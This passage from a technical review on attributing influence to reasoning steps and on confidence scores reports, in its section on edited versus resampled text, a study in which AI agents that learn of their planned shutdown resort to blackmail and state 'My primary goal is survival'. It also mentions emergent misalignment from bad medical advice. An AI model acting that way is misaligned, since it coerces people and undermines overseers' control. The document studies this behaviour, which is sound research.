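The factor $(1-\pi)$ has the same form as the $(1-p_y)$ in the gradient of a log-probability, but here its meaning is causal, because a step that the model would write anyway can't change the likely outcome. It also limits the advantage, which can't exceed 0.1 if the model would express the same content more than 90% of the time, however much the answer depends on that content. The low number of consequential steps therefore doesn't show that the other 98% are unnecessary.

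This built-in dependence also makes step advantage harder to use as a standard. A score that was just higher for more surprising content would agree with step advantage to some extent, because only surprising content can have a large advantage, though some surprising content has none.

The calculation depends on what counts as the same step. If only the exact wording counts, $\pi$ is usually tiny, and the alternatives include every paraphrase of the step. The two advantages are then nearly equal, and both are close to zero for a step whose content was certain to appear. Getting 0.85 in every row requires grouping sentences by meaning, which the similarity filter in counterfactual importance is meant to do. Du and colleagues give this difficulty as their reason for not testing the leave-one-out version.

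Which measure is better depends on the purpose. Step advantage identifies the points where a still-open outcome was settled, which helps explain why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Finding out whether the model uses a particular number requires comparing the original text with text in which that number is different.

### Edited text or resampled text?

The replacement text can come from the model or from a person. Macar and colleagues call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

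Macar and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy sentences in a well-known test scenario. An AI system that reads company email learns that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from other responses, by the same model or a different one. For on-policy sentences, they sampled many continuations at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

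The off-policy sentences hardly changed the blackmail rate, while some on-policy sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. The model also continued as if the sentence were not there in about a quarter of the off-policy cases, compared with 11% of the on-policy ones.

Fluency alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. When an AI agent with access to the model's log-probabilities wrote the inserted sentences, they still had less effect than the on-policy ones. Macar and colleagues conclude that matching the model's own distribution matters more than the raw probability of the tokens. Alternatively, on-policy sentences may fit the situation better. "However, that's speculative" refers to the thought just before it, whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere.

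The contrast was less clear on math problems, where the model ignored 32% of on-policy sentences but only 9% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in math depend less on context.

So neither kind of replacement is always fairer. Resampling shows what would have happened if the model had taken another of its likely paths, which is the natural comparison for explaining its usual behavior. But it can't test a step that the model always writes. If the model never writes 6 in the notebook problem, someone has to insert it to find out whether the answer follows it, even though the model may correct it as a mistake.

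Models can also regenerate a sentence's content after researchers remove it. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, the number of times they have to resample before its content stops coming back. They also define counterfactual++, a stricter version of counterfactual importance that only uses rollouts where the content never reappears. In the blackmail scenario, statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling and had importance close to zero (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003), while statements of a plan scored higher.

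The result for plans is harder to interpret because the filter depends on what the model wrote later. A rollout that never again mentions a plan to threaten the manager will rarely end in a threat, regardless of the original sentence's effect, so the filter may account for some of the plans' high score.

### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du and colleagues tested whether language models can judge a step's importance from the text, which would make thousands of rollouts unnecessary. They used four Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters. As judges, the models read the problem, the correct answer and the full response, then rated a step's advantage from −1 to 1. Du and colleagues also trained the same four models as critics, using rollout results from five of the six benchmarks. The tests used responses held back from training and the sixth benchmark.

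They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a critic ranks 1,000 steps, 20 of which are consequential. At each point in the list, precision is the share of steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of the 20 found so far. The area is roughly the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. It is 1 if all 20 come first, and about 0.02 for a random order.

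Even a perfect reader would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. To estimate a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, Du and colleagues used the advantages from half of the rollouts to predict the labels from the other half. The table gives the results for responses by the smallest model with thinking off.

| | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
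| Random order | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.065–0.10 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |

Without training, the best judge reached only 0.065 over all the held-back responses and 0.080 on the sixth benchmark. The ceiling is not a strict limit, because the half-sample advantages used as predictions are themselves noisy. On incorrect responses from the sixth benchmark, for example, some critics reached a precision of 0.72 for the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, above the ceiling of about 0.6.

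Critics may do better on incorrect responses simply because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. The pattern also depends on the definition of influence. When Du and colleagues used the chance of a correct answer instead of the chance of the model's own answer, the critics scored lower overall but, relative to a random order, did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones.

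A reader also can't fully infer a sentence's advantage from the text, because it depends on what else the model might have written. In the notebook table, the same sentence's advantage ranges from 0.01 to 0.77 depending on those alternatives. A critic trained on one model's rollouts can learn some of what that model tends to write, but a general-purpose judge has to guess.

Judges are better at finding logical errors than at recognizing causal influence. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, replaced one step in each of 450 correct math solutions with an illogical one. Three models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions but identified the altered step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that a judge can recognize influence,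 because a step's validity doesn't determine whether it affects the answer.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 participants which of four earlier steps had influenced a later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Levy and colleagues counted a step as influential if deleting only that step changed the meaning of the next sentence the model wrote. In one question, about an easy multiplication problem, the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and deleting it only changed which remark came next. The participants may have been looking for steps that affected the solution, but the test only measures effects on the next sentence.

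## Do confidence scores respond to the links between reasoning steps?

Unlike rollouts, confidence scores take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities while writing. People use them mainly to choose among several solutions to the same question, assuming that the model's most confident solution is also well reasoned. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim tested this assumption by disrupting the links between steps and checking whether selecting by score still produced correct answers. Accuracy fell only slightly, and they concluded that the scores mainly reflect fluency, though their tables support a weaker conclusion.

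### Three scores, and how they pick an answer

Kim and Kim tested three scores, each based on an average over the tokens of a solution. Mean log-likelihood is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-likelihood, so the two rank solutions identically. The entropy score is the negative of the average entropy, so more concentrated predictions score higher.

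The third score, self-certainty, comes from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. It measures how far the predicted distribution is from a uniform one. For a solution of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\, p_{i,j}\big),$$

where $p_{i,j}$ is the probability of vocabulary token $j$ at position $i$. It is zero if all tokens are equally likely. Every token in the vocabulary has the same weight in the sum, so the many unlikely tokens largely determine the result. The table shows this for two predictions over a vocabulary of four tokens.

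| Probabilities | Log-probability of the first token | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.50, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | −0.69 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

The second prediction splits most of its probability almost evenly between two tokens, yet it has the higher self-certainty because it gives the other two tokens lower probability. The name "self-certainty" is therefore slightly misleading.

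In best-of-N selection, here with N = 10, the model writes ten solutions to a question, a scoring model scores each one in a single pass, and the program keeps the solution with the highest score. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the chosen solution has the right final answer. If six of the ten solutions are right, picking one at random succeeds 60% of the time, so selecting by score is useful only to the extent that it does better than that.

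### Disrupting the solutions

Kim and Kim disrupted the solutions only while scoring them. The final answers stayed the same, so a disruption could affect accuracy only by changing which solution ranked first.

In the most direct disruption, Kim and Kim blocked the scorer's attention to the earlier steps, and sometimes to the question too, so it scored "5 × 4 = 20" without access to "so paid: 5". They also shuffled the sentences or replaced the scorer with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. They tested paraphrasing solutions and cutting off their later parts only on Qwen's solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems.

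The paper has two versions whose tables partly differ. The figures below for blocked attention and Phi's average accuracy come from one version. The other figures come from the second, except where figures from both are given.

With attention blocked, average accuracy with self-certainty fell from 51.77% to 49.98% for Qwen, from 32.02% to 29.70% for Llama and from 32.35% to 32.11% for Phi. The average loss is 1.5 points, although the text reports a loss below 1%. The next table gives accuracy with self-certainty for the original solutions, the shuffled ones and the small scorer, in that order. The averages are calculated from the figures for each benchmark.

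| Benchmark (questions) | Qwen | Llama | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 95.6, 95.6, 95.0 | 46.2, 41.4, 38.0 | 49.6, 48.8, 44.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (198) | 52.0, 44.4, 45.0 | 29.3, 24.2, 26.0 | 21.7, 27.8, 22.7 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 36.4, 36.4, 36.1 | 30.1, 28.1, 28.1 | 32.7, 32.2, 32.3 |
| LogiQA (651) | 52.2, 53.0, 49.2 | 38.9, 36.9, 36.1 | 36.9, 36.7, 33.8 |
| AR-LSAT (230) | 22.6, 20.9, 24.3 | 15.7, 20.0, 16.5 | 20.9, 27.4, 20.9 |
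| Average | 51.8, 50.1, 49.9 | 32.0, 30.1, 28.9 | 32.4, 34.6, 30.7 |

Shuffling sometimes lowered accuracy substantially. Qwen lost 7.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Llama lost about 5 points on both GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500. With the small scorer, Qwen's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 52.0% to 45.0% in one version of the paper and to 32.8% in the other.

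These losses mostly don't show in the text because Kim and Kim average over all three scores. For Llama, the small scorer lowered accuracy with self-certainty by 3.1 points but raised accuracy with log-likelihood by 4.7, so the overall average hardly moved. Log-likelihood seems to have been favoring bad Llama solutions, since on MATH-500 it picked a correct solution only 21% of the time, compared with 46% for self-certainty. Disrupting a score that favors bad solutions can easily raise accuracy, so the rise probably doesn't mean that the small model is a better judge of reasoning. Kang and colleagues similarly found that, with Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity tended to favor responses that contained no answer, often because the model had started repeating itself or had stopped early.

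### Was there anything to lose?

A disruption can't reveal much if the score wasn't already helping. On GPQA-Diamond, Phi's solutions were right 23.9% of the time on average, while those chosen by self-certainty were right 21.7% of the time, slightly worse than choosing at random. AR-LSAT questions have five options, and none of the three models scored far above the 20% expected from guessing. Phi's higher average after shuffling comes entirely from these two benchmarks, where it gained 12 and 15 questions, which could be due to chance.

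The GSM8K figures look wrong. Qwen scored 95.6% on MATH-500 but only 36.4% on GSM8K, which contains easier, grade-school problems. Kang and colleagues got 82% on GSM8K by taking the first usable answer from Llama-3.1-8B, and Phi scores between 81% and 86% in another of Kim and Kim's tables. Most likely, the grading program marked many correct answers as wrong. If so, the GSM8K results provide little evidence of how well any of the scores select answers.

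Qwen's results on MATH-500 have the opposite problem. Choosing a solution by any of the three scores gave a correct answer 93% to 96% of the time, which suggests that most of the ten solutions were usually right and almost any choice would have done well. This matters most for the paraphrasing and truncation tests, which Kim and Kim ran only on Qwen with MATH-500.

Paraphrasing lowered the results for self-certainty and log-likelihood by 0.2 points, or one question in 500. Kim and Kim count this as evidence that the scores don't respond to reasoning, but paraphrasing was meant to keep the logic and change the wording. If the scores depended mainly on fluency, paraphrasing should have changed the ranking. A ceiling effect fits the result better than either explanation.

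The truncation test also mixes units. Kim and Kim kept the first 1,000 to 30,000 tokens of each solution and report that 5,000 to 10,000 are enough. They compare these limits with an average length of about 22,000 characters, which is only 5,000 to 8,000 tokens for typical text, so most of the limits left the average solution nearly or completely intact.

For Llama, the loss of 2.3 points from blocked attention may be a large part of what the score contributed, even though it is small relative to an accuracy of 32%. When Kang and colleagues used self-certainty to choose among eight solutions, accuracy on four benchmarks was on average only 4.1 points higher than with the first usable answer. A loss of 2.3 points could therefore be about half of the benefit, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ.

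Even so, the scores clearly remain partly useful without the links, because many mistakes are visible within a single step. A scorer given only "5 × 4 = 24" can still assign the 24 a low probability. It can't detect the mistake in "6 × 4 = 24", which is correct arithmetic but doesn't follow from "so paid: 5". If most wrong solutions contain mistakes visible within a single step, blocking attention will do little harm to selection, even if the full score responds to broken links. Kim and Kim's experiment therefore shows that selection mostly doesn't need the links, not that the scores are unaffected by them.

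### Subtracting the fluency

Kim and Kim propose a contrastive score that subtracts part of the confidence that remains without the links:

$$R_{\text{causal}}(y) = R(y) - \alpha\,\widehat{R}(y)$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary score of solution $y$, $\widehat{R}$ is the same score with attention blocked, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. Suppose "5 × 4 = 20" has a mean log-probability of −0.2 in context and −1.4 alone, while a stock phrase has −0.3 in context and −0.4 alone. The ordinary scores differ by 0.1, but the contrastive scores are 0.5 and −0.1, a difference of 0.6, so the step that depends on earlier steps stands out more.

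With $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula equals half the ordinary score plus half the difference $R - \widehat{R}$, so it still partly reflects fluency. Setting $\alpha = 1$ leaves only the difference, which isolates the effect of context. If confidence were useful because of the links between steps, this version should select well, but it lowered average accuracy from 51.8% to 49.2% for Qwen and from about 32% to 28.5% for Phi, and left Llama at about 32%.

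According to the text, the contrastive score with $\alpha = 0.5$ improved average accuracy by 0.39 points. In one version of the paper, the table contradicts this, with slightly lower accuracy on all five benchmarks when nothing was disrupted. In the other version, the table matches the text. The average rises from 38.72% to 39.11%, with gains on three benchmarks and losses on two. The largest gain, 1.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, is nine more correct choices out of 594, eight of them from Phi. A second variant, which blocked attention differently, averaged 38.59%, slightly below ordinary self-certainty. The evidence that the contrastive score improves selection is therefore very weak.

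The claim that the contrastive score is sensitive to the links has more support. Shuffling lowered its accuracy by 1.0 points and the small scorer lowered it by 4.0, compared with 0.5 and 2.2 for ordinary self-certainty. Kim and Kim give the contrastive score's losses as 0.17 and 1.44 points, but those numbers are how far its accuracy was below that of self-certainty under each disruption. Only the shuffling result is direct evidence about the links, because a small scorer is also worse at many other things.

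The difference $R - \widehat{R}$ measures how much the earlier text raises the model's confidence in the later text, with all of the text held fixed. So $R_{\text{causal}}$, despite its name, doesn't measure a step's causal influence on the answer. A sentence that repeats an earlier result would have a large difference, because the earlier text makes it easy to predict, even if removing the sentence wouldn't change the answer.

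### Confidence does help select answers

In Kang and colleagues' main comparison, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 47.9% over four math and code benchmarks using the first usable answer and 52.7% using the answer with the highest self-certainty. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, reached 56.2% without using confidence. Giving more votes to solutions ranked higher by self-certainty raised this only to 56.5%. Self-certainty is more useful for writing code, where solutions may all differ, so voting doesn't work.

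Kang and colleagues argue that self-certainty responds to links between steps, because an early mistake lowers the model's confidence in later ones. They show two solutions to the same quadratic equation. The first contains a mistake at the start and correct calculations after it, but its later steps still have lower self-certainty than those of the second. However, the first solution factors the equation while the second uses the quadratic formula, so the choice of method could also explain the difference. Comparing the first solution with a version that corrected only the initial mistake would have been cleaner.

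Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, got larger gains by discarding most of the solutions. They define a token's confidence as the negative average log-probability of the $k$ most likely tokens, which is high when one token is much more likely than the others. One of their scores averages this over the last 2,048 tokens of a solution. Starting with 512 solutions, they kept the 10% with the highest confidence and took a vote weighted by confidence. The table shows some results on math competition problems.

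| Model and competition | Single solution | Majority vote | Vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

This filter beat the majority vote in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and its average gain across all 14 was 2.3 points. The 14-point gain in the first row is about four problems, because the HMMT set has only 30. Weighting all 512 votes by average confidence, without the filter, changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the filter's losses to overconfidence on problems the model gets wrong, and list this as a key limitation.

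These results are compatible with Kim and Kim's. Fu and colleagues show that confidence can identify better solutions, and Kim and Kim ask what information in the text makes that possible. The scorer in *Deep Think with Confidence* always had the full context, so its low confidence in a solution could come from a broken link between steps or from unusual wording.

Confidence doesn't reliably select better reasoning either. Two solutions can reach the same answer with reasoning of very different quality, so *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) rates the faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factual accuracy of a model's most confident solutions. Across nine open models and six benchmarks, choosing by confidence improved reasoning quality in some cases and worsened it in others.

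### Agents that are surest of their wrong steps

Confidence scores can also rank worse options above better ones. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to estimate, before an AI agent acts on a website, phone or command line, whether the action will advance its task. One baseline was the inverse perplexity of the action's text, which equals the exponential of its mean log-probability.

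The measure of ranking quality is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5. The ranges below cover GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Next.

| Benchmark | Perplexity | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (recorded websites) | 0.34–0.37 | 0.32–0.36 |
| AMEX (phone screens) | 0.68–0.75 | 0.62–0.74 |
| InterCode-Bash (command line) | 0.48–0.60 | 0.49–0.58 |

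On Mind2Web, a wrong step outscored a correct one about two times in three. With GPT-5.4, the share of correct steps fell from 19.4% to 12.4% when Zeng and colleagues set aside the half with the worst perplexity. In another test, 17.9% of steps were correct when the agent reconsidered the quarter with the worst perplexity, compared with 19.7% when it reconsidered a random quarter and 18.3% when it reconsidered none.

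Strict labeling doesn't seem to explain perplexity's low scores. A Mind2Web step counts as correct only if it matches a recorded reference action, so reasonable alternatives count as wrong. Zeng and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 relabel the steps more leniently, but perplexity still scored only 0.26 to 0.39.

Zeng and colleagues don't explain why the ranking is reversed. One possibility is that an agent stuck in a loop assigns high probability to its repeated action, even though the action is useless. Perplexity did contain information on Mind2Web, because reversing its ranking would give an AUC of about 0.65. But the same reversal would make the ranking worse on AMEX, and nobody can tell which direction to use without labeled steps. A fourth benchmark, on live websites, adds little for GPT-5.4, because the model's interface returned no log-probabilities for 46% of the calls and they filled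 in a neutral value.

The paper's own method scored between 0.64 and 0.78 on all four benchmarks. It asks a language model to judge each proposed action and shows it similar past actions and whether each was useful. Of the half of the Mind2Web steps that the method rated highest, 28.8% were correct. The method uses the outcomes of earlier actions, which can't be obtained from the probability of an action's wording.

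### A correct solution and an influential step

A score that predicts correctness well may not measure influence well, and vice versa. If a model has memorized the answer to a well-known problem, it may write every step with high confidence and finish with the right answer, although no step changed that answer. A confidence score would correctly mark this solution as reliable, but rollouts would give each step an advantage of about zero.

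Conversely, a score that treats low confidence as a sign of bad reasoning can mark a solution down for a step that strongly influenced its answer. Fu and colleagues observe that words such as "wait", "however" and "think again" tend to have low confidence, and they associate clusters of these words with later mistakes. Discarding hesitant solutions can therefore raise accuracy on average. But in the geometry problem that Du and colleagues studied, a single expression of doubt influenced the answer more than most steps did.

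## How can one test whether an attribution score is confounded by fluency?

An attribution score can agree with causal influence merely because surprising steps are sometimes influential. It can also correlate with fluency and still measure influence well. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure the score, fluency and influence of the same steps, then change one while keeping the others as steady as possible.

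### What to record

For each reasoning step, the researcher records its attribution score, length and position, along with an independent estimate of its influence, such as step advantage.

Fluency needs to be measured in several ways. Kim and Kim give formulas for a step's mean log-probability with full context, after the question alone, and with no other text. The measurement with no other text isolates fluency, but the one with full context also depends on how predictable the step's content is at that point in the solution.

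Part of the gap between these two versions may come from repetition, because a word that has already appeared becomes more likely later, even if it was only a distraction. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports surprisal results for Dutch language models that fit this pattern. A researcher can check for this effect by scoring the step again after unrelated text that contains the same words.

Length matters because many scores are sums over tokens. A 40-token step with a mean log-probability of −0.5 has a total surprisal of 20, while a 5-token step with a mean of −2.5 has a total of 12.5. If the attribution score is also a sum, long steps will tend to score high on both, and the two will correlate even if they are unrelated at the token level. Averaging both per token, or comparing only steps of similar length, reduces this problem.

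### Comparing the score with simpler rankings

A useful first check is to rank the steps by surprisal alone, by position alone (nearest the answer first) and at random, and to compare how well each ranking finds the steps that rollouts show to be consequential. Suppose the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.10 for the attribution score, 0.09 for surprisal, 0.05 for position and 0.02 for a random order. The attribution score does five times as well as the random order, but surprisal does almost as well as the attribution score and is much easier to compute.

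The random ranking is a useful baseline even for well-known methods. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, had a second language model rewrite a text's highest-scoring tokens until a classifier changed its label. The better the attribution score, the fewer tokens this should take. On movie-review sentences, changing the label of a fine-tuned Gemma-2B model took rewriting 33.5% of the tokens on average when they were ranked by gradient length, and 44.6% when they were ranked randomly. The figure for integrated gradients was 45.7%, though these were computed with only five points along the path. When a general-purpose version of the model sorted news stories by topic, no method consistently beat the random ranking.

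Consequential steps are so rare that simple measures of success, such as accuracy, are misleading. In the smallest model that Du and colleagues studied, 1.8% of steps were consequential with thinking off, so a method that labeled every step unimportant would be right 98.2% of the time. Because consequential steps are rare, controlling for other variables also takes a lot of data. A thousand steps contain about 18 consequential ones, and dividing them into five bands of surprisal leaves an average of fewer than four per band. Getting 50 per band would take about 14,000 steps and 700,000 rollouts. Du and colleagues have published their rollouts, so a researcher could compute attribution scores for those solutions instead of generating new ones. Steps from the same solution resemble one another, so error bars should come from resampling whole problems, not single steps.

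Noise in the influence estimates also limits how strongly any attribution score can correlate with them. Suppose 2% of steps change the chance of the answer by 0.31, the median size of the changes Du and colleagues labeled as consequential, and the other steps change nothing. If each estimate compares 50 rollouts before a step with 50 after it, and the chances are near 0.5, most of the variation in the estimates is noise. Even a perfect attribution score would correlate with them at only about 0.40. A correlation of 0.30 would then be very good, so the result needs to be reported alongside this noise ceiling.

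### Controlling for fluency

The next question is how much of the agreement between score and influence remains among equally fluent steps. A partial correlation gives a first answer. It removes from both quantities whatever a straight-line relationship with fluency can predict, and correlates what is left:

$$r_{SI \cdot F} = \frac{r_{SI} - r_{SF}\, r_{FI}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SF}^2)(1 - r_{FI}^2)}}$$

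Here $S$ is the score, $I$ the influence and $F$ the fluency. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Score and influence | Score and fluency | Fluency and influence | Left after control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the first row, fluency accounts for all of the score's 0.40 correlation with influence, since a score related to influence only through fluency would have the same correlation (0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40). In the second row, the score is just as strongly correlated with fluency, but it also contains information about influence that fluency does not.

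The last row repeats the first with a poorer measurement of fluency, which correlates at 0.8 with true fluency. A correlation of 0.20 now remains, although the score still contains only fluency and noise. Random noise in the influence estimates can't cause this error, because it shrinks both correlations with influence by the same factor and so leaves the first row's remaining correlation at zero. A small remaining correlation is therefore weak evidence that a score measures influence, unless it persists across several measurements of fluency.

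Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, ran a similar control on a real attribution score. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, here wrong medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They scored each token of the training responses by how much training had raised its log-probability. The score correlated with the original model's surprisal at 0.68. Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic, since a token that is already likely has little log-probability left to gain.

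Words of unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were overrepresented among the top-scoring 1% of tokens, by a factor of 2.4 in Llama and 2.6 in Qwen. Masud and Parvez then divided all tokens into five bands of surprisal and repeated the comparison within each band. The median factor was still 1.86 in Llama but only 1.10 in Qwen. So in Qwen, these words scored high largely because the original model had given them low probability.

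### When the control removes real signal

A score may still be useful even if its partial correlation is near zero. A step may be surprising because it changes the course of the solution, and controlling for its probability then removes the effect the researcher wanted to find. Step advantage is partly tied to probability by definition, because a step that the model was almost certain to write can't have a large advantage.

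Suppose a set of solutions contains 90 routine steps, all predictable and without influence, and 10 turning points, all surprising and influential. A perfect measure of influence would rank these steps exactly as surprisal does, so nothing would be left after controlling for surprisal. A score that measured only surprisal would give the same result. Regression can't distinguish the two scores because the data contain no surprising steps without influence. Adding ten garbled asides would make it possible to distinguish them, because surprisal would rank the asides with the turning points, while a good measure of influence would rank them with the routine steps.

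The Qwen result in *TAME* may involve the same error. When the advice is dangerous, "perfectly" in "perfectly safe" probably has high surprisal under an ordinary model. If this false assurance spreads the bad behavior, controlling for surprisal removes part of the cause.

A partial remedy is to control for the log-probability of the step's wording alone, computed without the question or the earlier steps. This removes the effect of stock phrases and awkward grammar but keeps most of the surprise that comes from the step's content. It isn't enough for gradient scores, because their factor $(1-p_y)$ depends on probability in full context when the scored tokens are also the output. It therefore makes sense to report results with this control and with full-context log-probability as the control. If the correlation survives the wording control but not the full-context one, the result is ambiguous.

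Matching is safer than regression when the relationship is curved, as it is for that factor, or when few steps have similar probabilities. The researcher pairs steps that have nearly equal log-probability, length and position but different influence, and counts how often the more influential one scores higher. If there are hardly any such pairs, matching makes the shortage obvious, whereas a regression hides it by extending a straight line. But matching on probability in full context can remove real signal. When surprise and influence always occur together, only an intervention can separate them.

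Masud and Parvez intervened by training a fresh, smaller model on the same text but leaving the top-scoring 40% of response tokens out of the training loss. The model still had these tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. The table shows how often the models then gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions, with 100 samples each.

| Training | Llama, 1B | Qwen, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
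| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Without a random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Without the top-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The high-scoring tokens clearly matter to this training in both model families, but choosing tokens by surprisal might have worked equally well. The random choice removed as many tokens as the score did, but less of the loss, because high-scoring tokens tend to be surprising. The top 10% alone held half of the total score in Llama, so leaving out the top 40% may have stopped most learning of any kind. The Llama student ended up close to its untrained state, with a coherence rating of 87.4, compared with 87.9 before training and 73.8 after ordinary training. Masud and Parvez acknowledge that they did not test equally surprising tokens for comparison. They also trained only one model per condition.

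### Changing the wording or the content

For reasoning steps and prompts, the most direct intervention is to edit the text. One kind of edit changes the text's probability but keeps its content. Kim and Kim had GPT-4o-mini reword each step separately, turning "We isolate the variable x" into "The variable x is separated from the remaining terms". Rewording can also produce several versions of a step with different log-probabilities, like the clipped and ordinary versions of the decisive sentence in the notebook problem. A score fails this test if it changes with the wording while the step's effect on the answer stays the same.

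To confirm that the effect stayed the same, the researcher has to change the 5 to a 6 in every version and run rollouts. With 50 rollouts on each side, a comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more when the probability is near 0.5, so this check has to average over many steps. If the score sums gradients over a long output, the researcher also has to reword the output, because the factor $(1-p_y)$ depends on the probabilities of the output tokens.

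One test is to change a prompt's content while keeping its probability about the same. Suppose a question about the cost of notebooks includes the text "Notebooks cost 4 dollars each and every third one is free. The shop opens at 9." Changing the 4 to a 5 and the 9 to an 8 leaves the text about as likely, but only the new price changes the answer. A score that measures influence should therefore be higher for the 4 than for the 9. If the two digits score about the same, or if their order follows their small differences in probability, the score fails the test.

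Matching probabilities requires fluent replacements, which the usual edits often fail to produce. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh called a text abnormal if its surprisal was higher than that of 99% of the original movie-review sentences. For the general-purpose Gemma model, deleting words made 20% to 81% of texts abnormal, depending on which attribution method chose the words. Using mask tokens made 93% to 99% abnormal, and having a language model fill the gaps made 1% to 11% abnormal. The attribution methods ranked similarly with all three editing models tested, but the ranking changed with deletion or masking.

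Their limit allows an edit to raise surprisal a good deal, so it is looser than requiring the edited text to match the original. The choice of model matters too. A Gemma model fine-tuned to classify the reviews flagged at most 2.3% of each kind of edit, even edits with mask tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that such training erodes the general knowledge of language needed to notice odd text, so a fine-tuned classifier measures fluency poorly.

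A researcher can plant a known cause in the prompt instead of estimating the influence of every step. When Du and colleagues added the sentence about an expert's opinion to their prompts, the share of answers that agreed with the expert rose from 37% to 95%. A good score should rank that sentence near the top for the posts where it switched the answer. To test for fluency, the researcher can then plant the sentence in both plain and awkward wording, and add an equally awkward sentence about something irrelevant. A strong hint is easy to detect, so a score that passes this test may still miss a subtle cause.

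The table lists the results that would point each way.

| Test | If the score measures influence | If the score follows probability |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same content | Score stays about the same | Score changes with log-probability |
| New content, same probability | Higher where the edit changes the answer | No relation to the effect of the edit |
| Planted cause beside an odd, irrelevant sentence | Cause ranks high in any wording | Rank depends on the wording |
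| Random weights | Score changes | Score changes |

Real scores will often be only partly confounded by fluency. If a planted cause always ranks first but its score doubles when the wording is awkward, the score is still good for finding the main cause within one text. It would be a poor choice for comparing texts or adding up contributions across steps.

### Why randomized weights don't settle it

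The last row of the table refers to a well-known test from image recognition. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether its heatmaps changed. They randomized the network all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, and one layer at a time. The gradient of the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so an explanation of the function has to change when the weights do. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, didn't depend on the weights. They also proposed comparing the heatmaps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

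Later work made the results of randomization tests harder to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that an explanation can pass by being noisy. It also points out that randomizing only the upper layers leaves some of the network's activity almost unchanged, so a good explanation should stay partly similar. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network less smooth, which adds noise to gradients. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020), the rank correlation between scores before and after randomizing the last layer was 0.30 for plain gradients and 0.49 for removing one feature at a time. A lower correlation is better on this test, so removal did worse even though it is a real intervention.

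A more basic limitation is that the test can't rule out confounding by fluency. A language model learns which wording is likely during training, and randomizing its weights erases that along with everything else it learned. A score that tracked only fluency would therefore change completely and pass. Failing the test is more informative, because it suggests that the score depends on something that doesn't require training, such as a token's position.

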